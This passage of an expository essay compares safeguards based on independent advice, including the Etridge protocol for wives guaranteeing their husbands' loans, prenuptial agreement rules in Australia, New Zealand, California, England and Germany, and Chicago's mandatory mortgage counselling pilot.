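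2. The bank contacts the wife directly. It explains that, for its own protection, it wants written confirmation from a solicitor acting for her, and that the purpose is to stop her from later disputing that the documents bind her.
3. The wife names a solicitor. She may choose the one already acting for her husband, but if that solicitor acts for both of them the bank must ask whether she would prefer someone else. The bank waits for her own reply before going any further.
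4. The bank sends her solicitor the financial facts. These ordinarily include the purpose of the new loan, its amount and terms, the husband's current debts and his overdraft limit. If he applied in writing, the bank sends a copy of the application. It needs his consent to do this, and if he refuses, the deal cannot go ahead.
5. If the bank suspects that the husband has misled his wife, or that she is not acting freely, it tells her solicitor why.
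6. The solicitor confirms in writing to have fully explained the documents and their practical implications to her. The solicitor does not have to confirm that she is acting of her own free will.

The fourth step probably improved the advice the most. Lord Hobhouse noted that before then, a solicitor might have had only the papers awaiting signature to work from. A solicitor who doesn't know that the husband already owes £200,000 can explain what a guarantee is, but can't tell his wife how likely she is to lose her home.

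In some respects the protocol requires less than National Westminster Bank already required of its own managers by December 1988, in an internal action sheet that a manager produced at Mrs Gill's trial. If there was any doubt, managers had to insist on independent advice about whether the underlying business proposal was viable, as well as about the guarantee. They also had to make sure that the solicitor witnessing the signature was not acting for the borrower.

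### What the solicitor must do

Lord Nicholls described the quality of the legal advice as the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals, and set out a "core minimum" for it. The solicitor must see the wife face to face, without her husband, and use plain language. The solicitor starts by explaining why he or she is involved, which is that the bank will rely on the meeting if the wife later says that her husband overbore her or that she did not understand.

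The solicitor then explains the documents and the possible consequences of signing them, including losing her home and going bankrupt. The solicitor should tell her the purpose, amount and main terms of the loan, the extent of her liability, and that the bank might lend more or change the terms without consulting her. They discuss what the property is worth and whether the couple have other means of repaying the bank. The solicitor must state clearly that she has a choice and that the decision is hers alone.

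Finally, the solicitor asks whether she wants to proceed, and whether she would like the solicitor to send the confirmation to the bank or negotiate with it. Negotiation could matter a great deal to someone who feels she cannot refuse outright. Suppose a husband borrows £60,000 and the bank later lends him another £140,000. Under an unlimited guarantee, his wife is liable for £200,000. If her solicitor had negotiated a £60,000 limit, she would be liable for only that amount. All the guarantees in the *Etridge* appeals were unlimited. Lord Hobhouse thought that any legal adviser should recommend a limit, and that a bank holding an unlimited guarantee from a wife should ask itself whether she had really received independent advice.

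The solicitor who advises the wife may also act for the husband or the bank. Lord Nicholls recognised that a wife may hold back in front of her husband's lawyer, and that the lawyer may put her interests second without realising it. But he also pointed out that a separate solicitor adds to the cost, that a wife may prefer a family solicitor to a stranger, and that someone who knows the couple's history may advise her better. The solicitor must be satisfied that acting for her is in her best interests and creates no conflict, and must think only of her interests when advising her. Solicitors therefore judge their own conflicts, which is a weak check if the husband is the firm's main client.

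A solicitor must refuse to continue if there is a real risk that other duties or interests will inhibit the advice, or if it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is grievously wronging the wife. The solicitor must also withhold the confirmation if the bank won't supply information the solicitor has asked for. But an unwise deal is not in itself a reason to refuse, and if the wife wants to sign against the solicitor's advice, the solicitor still sends the bank its confirmation. If the advice was poor, her claim is normally against the solicitor, and the bank keeps its security.

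### A joint loan that was one-tenth guarantee

The protocol treats a guarantee as risky and a joint loan as usually safe, but some loans combine the two. In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank* (2025), the Supreme Court set a clear rule for what a bank must do about these mixed loans.

Catherine Waller-Edwards began a relationship with Mr Bishop, a builder and property developer, in 2011. She was emotionally vulnerable but financially independent. According to *Economic abuse, the bank and the devil in the detail*, a comment on the case in *Legal Studies*, he persuaded her to exchange a home worth between £570,000 and £600,000 and savings of £150,000 for a house expected to be worth £750,000. The exchange was about even before deducting the debt already secured on the new house, which he later put at £233,081. She held 99 per cent of the property and he held 1 per cent, according to No5 Chambers'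 *Case Digest July 2025 No. 10* (2025).

In 2013 the couple remortgaged the house for £384,000. The bank understood from Mr Bishop that the money would pay off the existing mortgage and buy another property for the two of them to let. It also required him to clear a £25,000 car loan and £14,500 of credit card debt, which together made up 10.3 per cent of the loan. He actually used the loan to pay off the first charge and to make a divorce payment to his former wife. The couple's relationship ended after the remortgage, and he moved out. His partner's pension was too small to cover the payments, and in November 2021 the bank began proceedings to repossess the house.

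The county court judge found that Mr Bishop had exerted undue influence over her. But she lost there, in the High Court and in the Court of Appeal, because all three courts held that the bank was not on inquiry. The Court of Appeal treated the purpose of the whole loan as a matter of "fact and degree". As far as the bank knew, about nine-tenths of the money was for both of them, so the court classed the loan as joint borrowing.

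The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in June 2025. Lady Simler, who gave the judgment, reasoned that a joint loan does not make an accompanying guarantee any safer. The danger that a man has pressed his partner into taking on £39,500 of his debts is the same whether or not they borrow another £344,500 together. Lenders usually can't tell who will benefit from the money, but they can see from the application itself that one borrower is becoming liable for a debt that was not hers. If that part of the loan is more than trivial, the lender must follow the protocol.

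When 30 per cent of a loan was to pay off one partner's debts, the Court of Appeal's test required a bank official to guess how a judge would later characterise the whole loan. The official now only has to decide whether 30 per cent is trivial.

But the new test still depends on how the loan appears to the bank. One Savings Bank knew about the £39,500 because it had required Mr Bishop to clear those debts, but it didn't know about the payment to his former wife. If the application had shown only joint purposes, Ms Waller-Edwards would have lost, even if he had put the same pressure on her. The protocol may therefore not start if a man deceives the bank as well as his partner.

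Lawyers who advise lenders have focused on the work involved. Linklaters' *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol* predicts a greater burden on retail banks when they make new loans, and Simmons & Simmons' *Waller-Edwards* (2025) suggests that lenders may need to review how they approve them. *Undue Influence and Property Charges*, a set of slides by the barrister Batt (2025), predicts that costs will rise and old loans will become open to challenge. Lady Simler thought that lenders could comply simply and inexpensively. She may well be right about new loans, since a letter and a solicitor's appointment cost little compared with a £384,000 mortgage. But the lender can no longer send the letter for a loan made in 2013, and if the borrower can prove undue influence, the mortgage may not bind her.

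Scholars of economic abuse, a form of domestic abuse in which one partner controls or exploits the other's money, wanted the Court of Appeal's decision reversed. A comment in Legal Studies, whose abstract the Inner Temple Library posted in March 2025, described the appeal as a missed opportunity to reconsider what banks should do for victims, and set out how the Supreme Court could address the harm. In *UKSC on undue influence*, an email to other lawyers on the day of the judgment, McMeel (2025) wrote that Lady Simler cited a Legal Studies comment by Dr Rowan.

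### What guarantors understood and why they signed

Court cases show how individual guarantees went wrong. Two studies collected guarantors' accounts of their experience more broadly, but neither tested the *Etridge* protocol. One preceded it, and the other took place in Australia, where it did not apply.

In the early 1990s Belinda Fehlberg interviewed 22 guarantors, five borrowers, nine lenders and 13 lawyers in the UK, and published the results in 1997 as *Sexually Transmitted Debt*. All the guarantors had supported a loan to a spouse or partner, and 20 were women. *Darling, please sign this form* (Lovric and Millbank, 2003) recounts that half had signed in front of a solicitor, but none of these had thought the appointment was for legal advice. Most went on believing that the solicitor was only there to witness a signature. The guarantors consistently said they had felt they had no choice,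 for reasons that ranged from dependence on the borrower's income to physical violence, and five had never considered refusing.

Between 2000 and 2003, Lovric and Millbank surveyed 87 guarantors, 89 solicitors, 47 barristers and 46 judges in New South Wales, and reviewed litigated cases. Almost two-thirds of the guarantors were women. Men typically guaranteed the debts of their adult children or other relatives, and only two had guaranteed the debts of a spouse or partner, compared with 32 women. The study's title comes from the evidence of a Mrs Stavrianos, who told the court how her husband used to present her with documents: "He was asking me to sign it, not whether I would."

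Guarantors could give more than one answer about how they came to sign.

| What guarantors reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They trusted the borrower | 76% |
| They were nervous or worried from the start | 54% |
| They did not think signing involved any serious risk | 44% |
| They did not want to risk or damage the relationship | 41% |
| They did not think they had a choice | 34% |
| They did not understand what they were doing | 33% |
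| They could not read or understand the documents | 27% |

These percentages can't be applied to guarantors in general, because the researchers recruited partly through radio and a website, which would tend to attract people whose guarantees had gone badly. Only seven of the 112 lenders approached completed the survey, and the study could not establish how often lenders call on guarantees. It is somewhat reassuring that in both the survey and the court cases, about 65 per cent of the guarantors were women and the borrower was often in the room when they signed.

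Still, the answers show at least two problems. A third of the guarantors said they had not understood what they were doing, and a proper explanation might have changed their decision. But more than half had been worried from the start and signed anyway. Sixteen, 14 of them women, said they had been too scared to refuse.

Only 14 per cent of the guarantors, about a dozen people, had received legal advice beforehand. Of the ten who remembered the timing, five signed on the day they got the advice and two more within two days. One said the advice had clarified their thinking. Two said their lawyers openly favoured the borrower, and one of those lawyers warned that the loan would shrink if the guarantor did not sign quickly. A dozen people is too few to show what advice usually achieves, but the solicitors' answers also suggest that it may offer little protection. About a quarter of them saw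 it as their job to make sure that the guarantor understood. None said their job was to make sure that the guarantor was free from undue influence, and two thought they were there to protect the lender.

The protocol would have corrected some of this. Every guarantor would have known in advance that she was going to see a solicitor and why, and the solicitor would have had the borrower's figures. At the signing, 47 per cent of the guarantors had the borrower beside them. The protocol would not necessarily have prevented that, because Lord Nicholls required the husband to be absent only while the solicitor gave advice. Australia's current banking code goes further. Since February 2025, according to the law firm Coutts Legal, a bank that attends the signing must take reasonable steps to ensure that the borrower is not there.

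### The Australian rule in *Garcia*

In *Garcia v National Australia Bank Ltd* (1998), the High Court of Australia declined to follow *O'Brien*. It relied instead on its own decision in *Yerkey v Jones* (1939) and found for Jean Garcia. She and her husband had mortgaged property to support guarantees for his business after he assured her that there was "no danger", according to Australian Contract Law's *Garcia v National Australia Bank Ltd*. The bank did not explain the guarantees to her and was not on notice of any unconscionable dealing between the couple.

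Under the *Garcia* rule, as Lovric and Millbank summarise it, a wife can have a guarantee set aside if she gained nothing from it, she did not understand its essential effect, and the lender neither explained it nor recommended that she get legal advice. She does not have to prove that her husband did anything wrong.

If a bank took no precautions, a wife who misunderstood the guarantee could rely on *Garcia* in Australia even if her husband had neither misled nor pressured her. In England, her defence would fail at Lord Hobhouse's first question. A wife who understood the guarantee but signed because her husband threatened her would have a defence in England. In Australia, the *Garcia* rule on misunderstanding would not help her, and she would need another ground, such as undue influence itself.

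*Garcia* also covers fewer relationships. *Etridge* applies to any guarantor whose relationship with the borrower is not commercial. Lovric and Millbank found that Australian courts were divided over whether *Garcia* extends to unmarried partners and elderly parents, and that claims by in-laws and close friends had failed. Guarantors raised *Garcia* in 58 per cent of the litigated cases in their study and succeeded in about a quarter of those. New South Wales also has a broader statute on unjust contracts, but Lovric and Millbank found that judges applied it inconsistently.

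### Understanding without the power to refuse

Both countries' rules rely heavily on explanation, but a person who fully understands a document may still be unable to refuse to sign it. Judges in *Etridge* who otherwise agreed were divided on this problem. Lord Scott thought the bank needed to satisfy itself only that the wife understood the transaction. Lord Hobhouse expressly disagreed, regarding understanding as a possible first step but calling it a fallacy to confuse understanding with freedom from undue influence, a doctrine that exists to protect people who are capable of understanding what they sign. The High Court of Australia later faced the same problem in *Thorne v Kennedy*, which involved a bride who had received clear legal advice.

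One woman in the New South Wales study had a week to decide. Her husband harassed her every day, and she believed he would leave her and their two small children if she refused. She would have learned more about the mortgage from an hour alone with a solicitor, but her husband would have been no less likely to leave. She could have told the solicitor not to write to the bank, but the loan would have fallen through and her husband would have wanted to know why.

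The Lords knew that their protocol could not solve this, and aimed only to reduce the risk to what Lord Bingham called "an acceptable level". Lord Nicholls decided against making solicitors certify that the wife was free from undue influence. He said that solicitors lack the means to find out, that the cost would fall on the husband, and that the questions would outrage many wives. The Lords also wanted to protect lending. In *O'Brien*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson had warned that too much protection would make the wealth tied up in those homes "economically sterile", because lenders would refuse them as security.

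This is a good argument against investigating every marriage before every loan. It is less convincing as a claim about how much risk remains, because the Lords had no estimate of how many victims there were or what share of them a solicitor's advice would help. Lord Nicholls could only presume that the victims were a small minority, though he was probably right.

Lord Hobhouse saw room for something between a standard explanation and a full investigation. A bank can tell a loan backed by a sound business plan from one that merely postpones a failing company's collapse. He thought the second kind increased the risk of undue influence, so the bank should have to do more before relying on the wife's signature. About a fifth of the loans in the New South Wales survey were for businesses already in trouble. But in *Waller-Edwards* the Supreme Court ruled out a sliding scale of precautions, partly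 because a lender cannot judge how great the risk is in a particular case. Unless the bank actually suspects that something is wrong, a woman guaranteeing the debts of a collapsing business gets the same letter and appointment as one backing a sound business.

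## Signing a prenuptial agreement

A prenuptial agreement is a contract in which a couple decide, before they marry, who will get what if the marriage ends. It replaces some or all of the rules that a divorce court would otherwise apply. In New Zealand, for example, partners who have been together for more than three years generally share their relationship property equally, according to *When can a contracting out agreement be void or be set aside*, a guide by the law firm Rainey Collins. Suppose a couple separate with $1.2 million of relationship property, $1 million in his name and $200,000 in hers. By default, each would leave with $600,000. If they had agreed to each keep the property in their own name, she would leave with $200,000.

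When a couple signs a prenuptial agreement, nobody knows whether they will have children, who will stop work to raise them or who will fall ill. In *Prenuptial agreements*, by Kaye, Sarmas and colleagues, Australian family lawyers worry about this "crystal ball gazing". A solicitor advising on a guarantee has less to predict, because they can at least tell the client what the debt is.

Courts are wary of an agreement presented shortly before the wedding because it is so hard to refuse by then. Guests have replied, relatives have booked flights, and whoever refuses may have to explain a cancelled wedding to all of them. The partner asked to sign also has little time to negotiate or to find out what the other owns. The richer partner usually decides when to present the agreement, and can wait until refusing would be hardest.

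Threatening to call off the wedding unless the other person signs is lawful, since nobody has to marry. One barrister interviewed for Thompson's *Unreported nuptial agreements in England and Wales* (2025) argued that such a threat can't be undue influence, because someone who does not marry has no claim to give up. Courts therefore have to distinguish a hard bargain from a coerced one, and the role of legal advice in that decision varies by country.

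### Four ways of using advice

| Place | Is advice compulsory? | Waiting period | Can a judge refuse to enforce unfair terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, for each partner | None | Only on limited grounds, such as undue influence |
| New Zealand | Yes, for each partner | None | Yes, if they would cause serious injustice |
| California | No, but going without it takes a written waiver | Seven days | Yes for spousal support, rarely for property |
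| England and Wales | No, but it counts as evidence | None | Yes |
| Germany | A neutral notary explains the contract to both | None | Yes |

Before December 2000, Australian couples could not make a binding agreement before marrying, and those who made one during the marriage needed a court's approval to exclude the court's powers. Parliament then replaced court approval with a requirement for independent legal advice. Under section 90G of the *Family Law Act 1975* (AustLII), an agreement is binding only if each partner has received advice from an independent lawyer before signing, along with a signed statement from the lawyer confirming it. The advice must cover the agreement's effect on the client's rights and its advantages and disadvantages.

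Stacks Law Firm's *Was the binding financial agreement unfair?* explains that an earlier version of section 90G required the lawyer to advise whether the terms were prudent, fair and reasonable. Parliament later dropped this requirement, so a lawyer can now comply by setting out the pros and cons without giving an opinion on the deal. A court can also uphold an agreement despite defective advice if it would be unjust not to.

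New Zealand's section 21F similarly makes an agreement void unless each partner has had independent advice and a lawyer has witnessed each signature, according to the law firm Parry Field. A court can still uphold a defective agreement if the defect has not materially prejudiced anyone (District Court of New Zealand, 2021). "Independent" has a fairly strict meaning in New Zealand, whereas *Etridge* let a wife's solicitor act for her husband too. The law firm Edmonds Judd tells couples to use separate firms and to avoid any lawyer who has acted for the other partner, unless both give informed consent.

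California adopted its rule after the divorce of the baseball player Barry Bonds. On 5 February 1988, the day before their wedding, Bonds and his fiancée Sun, who had emigrated from Sweden, signed an agreement that each would keep what they earned during the marriage. Only he had lawyers. His salary later rose into the millions. In *In re Marriage of Bonds* (2000), the California Supreme Court upheld the agreement and treated her lack of a lawyer as only one factor in deciding whether she had signed voluntarily.

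The legislature tightened the law the next year. Under section 1615 of the state's Family Code, a court must treat an agreement as involuntary unless the partner contesting it had her own lawyer or, after being advised to get one, waived that right in a separate document. If she had no lawyer, she must also have received a written explanation of the rights she was giving up, in a language she knew well. She must also have had at least seven days between receiving the final agreement and signing it, and since 2020 this has applied even if she had a lawyer. Section 1612 is stricter about spousal support. Terms that limit her support are unenforceable if she had no lawyer when she signed, even if she waived that right, or if they are unconscionable by the time of the divorce.

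Waiving independent advice saves money for couples who have little to argue about. But someone who can pressure a partner into signing the agreement can probably get the waiver signed too. In Ireland, the *Civil Partnership and Certain Rights and Obligations of Cohabitants Act 2010* (Law Reform Commission, 2010) allows unmarried couples a narrower waiver, under which they can give up separate advice only if they have received legal advice together.

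In England and Wales, a judge decides at the divorce how much weight to give a prenuptial agreement. The leading case is *Radmacher v Granatino* (2010). A German heiress and her French fiancé had signed an agreement in Germany, about four months before their London wedding, in which each gave up all financial claims on the other. He had no lawyer of his own and did not know how much she was worth. The UK Supreme Court still held him to it, because he understood what it meant and could have taken advice.

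Since *Radmacher*, English courts uphold agreements that both partners entered freely and with a full appreciation of the implications, unless doing so would be unfair. Thompson recounts two examples Lord Phillips gave of agreements likely to be unfair. One leaves a partner in "a predicament of real need" while the other has enough, and the other lets one partner keep everything he earned while his partner looked after the home and family. *Domestic Abuse, Nuptial Agreements and Financial Remedies* reports that signing on the wedding day did not affect the validity of the couple's agreement in *HD v WB*.

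In 2014 the Law Commission proposed a binding "qualifying nuptial agreement", and it returned to the subject in a scoping report in December 2024. The UK Government's *A fairer end to relationships* (2026) takes up most of the scheme. Each partner would need independent legal advice and disclosure of the other's finances, and could not waive either. They could not sign in the 28 days before the wedding, and the agreement would have to be a valid contract, free of undue influence. A court could then depart from it only to meet needs.

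The 2026 proposal defines those needs more narrowly than the 2014 one, leaving out "discretionary needs", which it describes as lifestyle luxuries. The consultation closed on 14 August 2026, according to Fraser's *Summary of Government's Consultation on Fairer End to Relationships*. The government has promised legislation only "when parliamentary time allows".

German couples who want a marriage contract must make it before a notary, a legally trained public officer. The notary has to establish what they want, explain the consequences and ensure that an inexperienced partner is not disadvantaged. But the notary acts for neither partner, and so cannot bargain for the weaker one or urge her to hold out for better terms. Both partners normally attend together, whereas an English solicitor advising a wife who is guaranteeing her husband's debts must see her without him.

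In 2001 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court decided that the notary was not enough protection. The first of its two decisions that year concerned a woman who, while pregnant in 1976, had given up maintenance and agreed to cover most of the child support the father might owe. The court held that judges must review the content of an agreement that heavily burdens one partner and reflects the other's dominance. Since 2004 the Federal Court of Justice has divided this review into two steps. A judge first considers whether the contract was so one-sided when signed that it is void. If it was not, the judge considers whether relying on it would be an abuse given how the marriage turned out, including any events that no adviser foresaw.

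A notary's involvement also doesn't guarantee that people know what they have signed. One barrister told Thompson about a British client who was marrying in Italy and had signed papers, but did not know whether the papers included a choice of property regime. The client had signed up to a regime that kept the couple's property separate.

### *Thorne v Kennedy*

*Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), a High Court of Australia judgment, concerns a couple the courts called Ms Thorne and Mr Kennedy, who met in 2006 on a website for potential brides. She was 36, came from Eastern Europe, spoke a little English and had no substantial assets. He was a 67-year-old Australian property developer worth between $18 million and $24 million. He told her early on that she would have to "sign paper" because his money was for his children. In February 2007 she moved into his penthouse in Australia.

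- 8 August: Mr Kennedy told his solicitor to prepare an agreement.
- About 19 September: he told Ms Thorne that they were going to see solicitors, and that there would be no wedding unless she signed.
- 20 September: he drove her to an independent family law specialist, Ms Harrison, and waited in the car. Ms Thorne learned the terms for the first time. He had already flown her parents and sister to Australia.
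- 21 September: Ms Harrison put her advice in writing. His solicitors asked for a signature that day.
- 24 September: Ms Harrison explained her advice to Ms Thorne.
- 26 September: Ms Thorne signed.
- 30 September: the couple married.
- 5 November: she signed a second, almost identical agreement, as the first had required.

Under the agreement, Ms Thorne would get nothing if the couple separated within three years. If they separated later without children, she would get $50,000, less than 0.3 per cent of her husband's wealth. If he died while they were together, she would get a home worth up to $1.5 million and an income. She also acknowledged in the agreement that she could support herself without state benefits. The High Court thought this was probably an attempt to get round a rule that protects a spouse's right to maintenance if she would otherwise need those benefits.

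Ms Harrison told her client, Ms Thorne, not to sign. She wrote that the agreement protected only Mr Kennedy's interests, and that she feared Ms Thorne was signing only to stop the wedding from being called off. Ms Thorne understood her to say it was the worst agreement she had ever seen. Ms Harrison obtained a few minor changes, which concerned only what would happen if Mr Kennedy died. Ms Thorne was also worried only about that, and did not consider that he might leave her. During the November appointment, Mr Kennedy phoned to ask Ms Thorne how much longer she would be. Ms Harrison again urged her not to sign, but she signed the same day.

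They separated in August 2011. Ms Thorne asked the court to set aside both agreements and award her $1.1 million in property and $104,000 in maintenance. The trial judge set the agreements aside, finding that she had believed she had no choice. If the relationship ended, she would have "No job, no visa, no home, no place, no community". An appeal court reversed the decision, but in 2017 all seven High Court judges found for her.

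The judges gave different reasons. Five found both undue influence and unconscionable conduct. Unconscionable conduct means exploiting someone whose situation seriously impairs her ability to judge her own interests. According to Australian Contract Law's *Thorne v Kennedy*, Justice Nettle relied on unconscionable conduct, and Justice Gordon found unconscionable conduct but no undue influence. A court can find unconscionable conduct even if the person's will was independent and voluntary, so it does not have to decide whether she acted freely.

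The five judges also treated the advice as evidence in her favour, because signing terms she knows to be grossly unreasonable, even by the standards of prenuptial agreements, may itself be a sign that someone is under undue influence. An obvious objection is that anyone could then escape a bad bargain by ignoring a good lawyer. The judges limited the point by making the advice, and the time to reflect on it, one of several factors. The others include any threat to end the relationship, the couple's relative wealth and whether the terms were open to negotiation.

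Mr Kennedy could not rely on the fact that Ms Thorne had received advice, as a bank can under *Etridge*, because he had made the threat himself, knew how vulnerable she was and had created the urgency.

Ms Harrison could explain the agreement to Ms Thorne but could not change what would happen if Ms Thorne refused to sign. The University of Melbourne's *Thorn in the Side of Prenuptial Agreements?* notes that Ms Thorne's visa was about to expire and that she could not get another without the marriage. A right to stay in Australia, or money to go home and start again, would have helped her more than a third warning. The High Court noted that Mr Kennedy's ultimatum came with no offer to help her or her family return home.

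A waiting period would not have solved the problem either. Ms Thorne signed six days after first seeing the terms, so a seven-day wait would have delayed her by only a day. The 28-day rule proposed in England would have ruled out the first agreement but not the second, which she signed five weeks after the wedding. She no longer faced the wedding deadline by then, but her circumstances were otherwise the same. Only the general rules against undue influence and exploitation would have invalidated the second agreement.

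Powerlessness is a less convincing explanation for why Ms Thorne never considered that her husband might leave, although the trial judge thought it explained this too, according to DS Family Law's *Thorne & Kennedy* (2019). The judge may be right, but many engaged people who have money and secure immigration status can't imagine their own divorce either. If she was too hopeful, the advice failed to correct a misjudgement as well as failing to give her a way out.

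### Certainty and fairness

People who want prenuptial agreements to be binding argue that adults should be able to arrange their own affairs. In *Radmacher*, Lord Phillips thought it would be "paternalistic and patronising" to override a couple's agreement simply because the court knows best. Agreements can also spare people a slow and expensive dispute. One Australian solicitor told Kaye and colleagues that going to court could take three or four years, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and produce an outcome the couple could have agreed at the start. Of the 40 lawyers in that study, 27 thought prenuptial agreements should be available and seven opposed them.

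One English barrister told Thompson that couples should even be able to exclude provision for each other's needs, provided that both have lawyers and full disclosure. The barrister thought that agreements leaving someone with nothing were too rare to justify the uncertainty. Thompson replies that they are rare because lawyers warn their clients that a court won't enforce them. On the day of another interview, a barrister's chambers received a query about an agreement that gave one partner only the airfare back to the Philippines.

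Thompson's evidence suggests that review makes advice more effective. Barristers said they use the fairness test to persuade a wealthy client to offer more, since an overly harsh agreement may turn out to be worthless. Without the review, they could appeal only to the client's decency. Thompson (2026), in *A Fairer End?*, therefore argues that the government's narrower definition of needs would weaken the poorer partner's bargaining position. She also argues that stronger rights for unmarried partners would leave them with less to lose by refusing an ultimatum.

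Barristers told Thompson that the outcome of judicial review depends heavily on which judge hears the case, which makes it difficult to advise clients. But review can take account of events since the signing. In one case, a wife became seriously ill with cancer shortly before the separation, and the evaluator at a settlement hearing proposed generous provision for her for life despite the agreement.

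Binding agreements make most sense for couples who can predict their future reasonably well. Two people in their sixties, each with a house and grown-up children, know most of what they are giving up, but even an excellent lawyer can't tell a 28-year-old who may later leave work to raise children what she is giving up. Several of the Australian lawyers drew this distinction, and one refuses to act for young women without children if the couple's assets are unequal.

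### Does advice change what people sign?

There is very little evidence on how independent advice affects prenuptial agreements. No study discussed here compares the terms that couples agree with and without advice, or how often each group signs. Australia has no register of these agreements, and the law firm Mills & Reeve says England and Wales have no central record, so researchers mostly have to rely on lawyers' accounts. Kaye and colleagues describe an American analysis of 2,171 agreements that had reached the courts, in which the husband's median net worth at marriage was more than 21 times the wife's. The analysis doesn't show whether advice helped.

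Thompson's 23 interviews with barristers and settlement judges produced two clear examples of advice preventing a signature. In one, the poorer partner's lawyer would not accept a clause stating that both had entered the agreement freely. The agreement fell through and the couple never married. In the other, a man sent his fiancée a draft about six months before the wedding and offered to pay for her advice. The draft capped what she could receive at £2 million. Her barrister pointed out that she could not live long enough to reach the cap, and suggested they marry first and negotiate afterwards. When the barrister last heard from her, she was not going to have to sign before the wedding.

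These two examples show that advice can work, but not how often it does. The second woman also had time and a fiancé willing to wait. Both lawyers had done substantial work, and interviewees usually quoted fees above £3,000 for an agreement. Thompson found an online package for £1,380 that included a certificate and one hour of advice.

Of the 40 Australian lawyers, 35 said that power was always, often or sometimes imbalanced between the partners. Only two said it never was, reasoning that independent advice and negotiation resolved any imbalance. Those who answered "often" or "sometimes" did not share that confidence. All 40 had volunteered for the study and most were experienced specialists, so they may not represent the profession, but their clients probably received better advice than most.

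New York lawyers in an earlier study gave a more hopeful account, according to a submission published by the Australian Law Reform Commission (2019). They said they tried to make agreements fair and to keep them from becoming unconscionable later. But they were describing their own work, and there was no comparison group.

Lawyers also protect themselves. Almost all the lawyers in the Australian study worried about being sued by either partner, possibly decades later. When advising the poorer partner, some choose not to insist on financial disclosure, because an agreement made without it is easier to set aside. That may help her in a divorce, but she knows less when she signs. Others refuse the work. One solicitor will not draft agreements for men marrying women from abroad until the women have permanent residency, and tells the men to risk going to court instead. This may prevent an agreement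 like Ms Thorne's, or the couple may go to a less careful lawyer.

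## Counselling before a mortgage or bankruptcy

In September 2006 Illinois began requiring some mortgage applicants in ten Chicago zip codes to see a counsellor before they could borrow. Applicants in similar parts of the city faced no such rule, so researchers could compare people who had to take advice with people who did not. Such comparisons have rarely been possible for pension transfers, guarantees or prenuptial agreements. The researchers found that the rule had a large effect on the local mortgage market, but that little of it came from what the counsellors told borrowers.

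### Who had to see a counsellor

Illinois legislators passed the rule, House Bill 4050, to curb predatory lending, which roughly means lending on abusive terms or lending people more than they can afford. Earlier laws had targeted particular types of loan, and lenders had responded by designing new ones. For example, when regulators restricted mortgages with a large final payment, lenders turned to loans whose rate was fixed for two or three years and then rose steeply.

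Under the new rule, whether applicants needed counselling depended on both the loan and their credit score, a number from 300 to 850 that lenders use to judge how likely someone is to repay.

| Credit score | When counselling was compulsory |
|---|---|
| 620 or below | Always |
| 621 to 650 | If the loan was interest-only, had a rate that could change within three years, relied on income the lender had not verified, or was a repeat refinancing within 12 months. The triggers in the next row also applied |
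| Above 650 | If the debt could grow over time, the loan had a penalty for early repayment, or closing costs exceeded 5 per cent |

Only state-licensed lenders had to comply, because Illinois had no authority over federally chartered banks. State-licensed lenders had made 64 per cent of the area's mortgages in 2005, according to *The Effectiveness of Mandatory Mortgage Counseling* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2014).

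The borrower had ten days to contact a counselling agency certified by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In a one- to two-hour session, the counsellor explained the terms of the offer, checked the borrower's income and expenses, and warned of common pitfalls. The counsellor was not supposed to pick the best mortgage for the borrower, and the borrower was free to ignore any warning. Afterwards the counsellor recorded in a state database whether the loan seemed overpriced, unaffordable or fraudulent, and whether the borrower understood it.

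The lender had to pay the $300 fee. Some brokers made borrowers give them the money first and then wrote the agency a cheque, according to Housing Action Illinois' *Findings from the HB 4050 Predatory Lending Database Pilot Program* (2007), a report on the experience of the 11 agencies involved. The county would not record a mortgage without a certificate of counselling or exemption, and a lender that made a clerical mistake could lose its right to foreclose.

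### How researchers built a comparison group

The ten zip codes were poorer than the rest of Chicago and already had more defaults, so comparing them with the whole city would have been misleading. The economists Agarwal, Amromin, Ben-David, Chomsisengphet and Evanoff instead picked 12 other Chicago zip codes with similar incomes, poverty, unemployment and minority populations. Among loans made in 2005, 14.0 per cent of those in the pilot area and 13.7 per cent of those in the comparison area defaulted within 18 months. The economists also compared each loan in the pilot area with a similar one made elsewhere in the city in the same month.

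They then compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose defaults rise from 17 to 20 per cent in the pilot area and from 17 to 25 per cent in the comparison area. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, so the rule is estimated to have reduced defaults by five percentage points. The estimate is right only if defaults would have changed by the same amount in both areas without the rule, which is a demanding assumption for a period when the US housing market was starting to collapse.

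### Fewer lenders, fewer loans and fewer defaults

Many lenders left the pilot area. *Predatory Lending and the Subprime Crisis* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2013) reports that the number of active state-licensed lenders there fell from 89 to 46. Applications to these lenders fell by 51 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in the comparison area, and the number of loans they made fell by 61 per cent. Lenders exempt from the rule did not pick up the lost business, probably because they served customers with better credit.

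*Do Financial Counseling Mandates Improve Mortgage Choice and Performance?*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2009), reports that applications to the most affected lenders fell by up to 73 per cent. But the underlying estimate is a drop of 0.727 in the logarithm of applications, which is a fall of about 52 per cent. On that reading, the two papers roughly agree.

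They disagree about why defaults fell. In 2009 the economists estimated that borrowers with credit scores of 620 or below, who all had to have counselling, were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to default within 18 months than similar borrowers elsewhere. Before the pilot, about 17 per cent of such borrowers had defaulted. Loans from lenders that had stayed in the area also improved, so the departure of bad lenders could not fully explain the change. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to lenders becoming more careful because outsiders would review their loans.

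In the 2013 paper, Agarwal and colleagues found a fall of 6 to 7 percentage points, from about 27 per cent, among low-score borrowers who used state-licensed lenders. The fall was statistically significant only in the comparison with individually matched loans. It disappeared when they looked only at lenders that had stayed, so they concluded that the departure of other lenders had caused it.

It is also unclear how long the improvement lasted. According to the American Economic Association's *Steering clear of risky mortgages* (2020), a summary of the economists' final paper on the pilot, defaults in the counselled group were lower for about a year and a half and then caught up. In the 2013 paper, however, the results at 36 months were similar to those at 18. The evidence for the fall in lending is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the fall in defaults, and under either explanation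 for the fall in defaults, the advice itself contributed little.

### What counselled borrowers did

At the lenders that stayed, Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the advice led borrowers with credit scores of 620 or below to avoid the loans that counsellors warned about. These borrowers didn't get lower interest rates either. They did borrow slightly less relative to the value of their homes, about $1,500 less for an average borrower.

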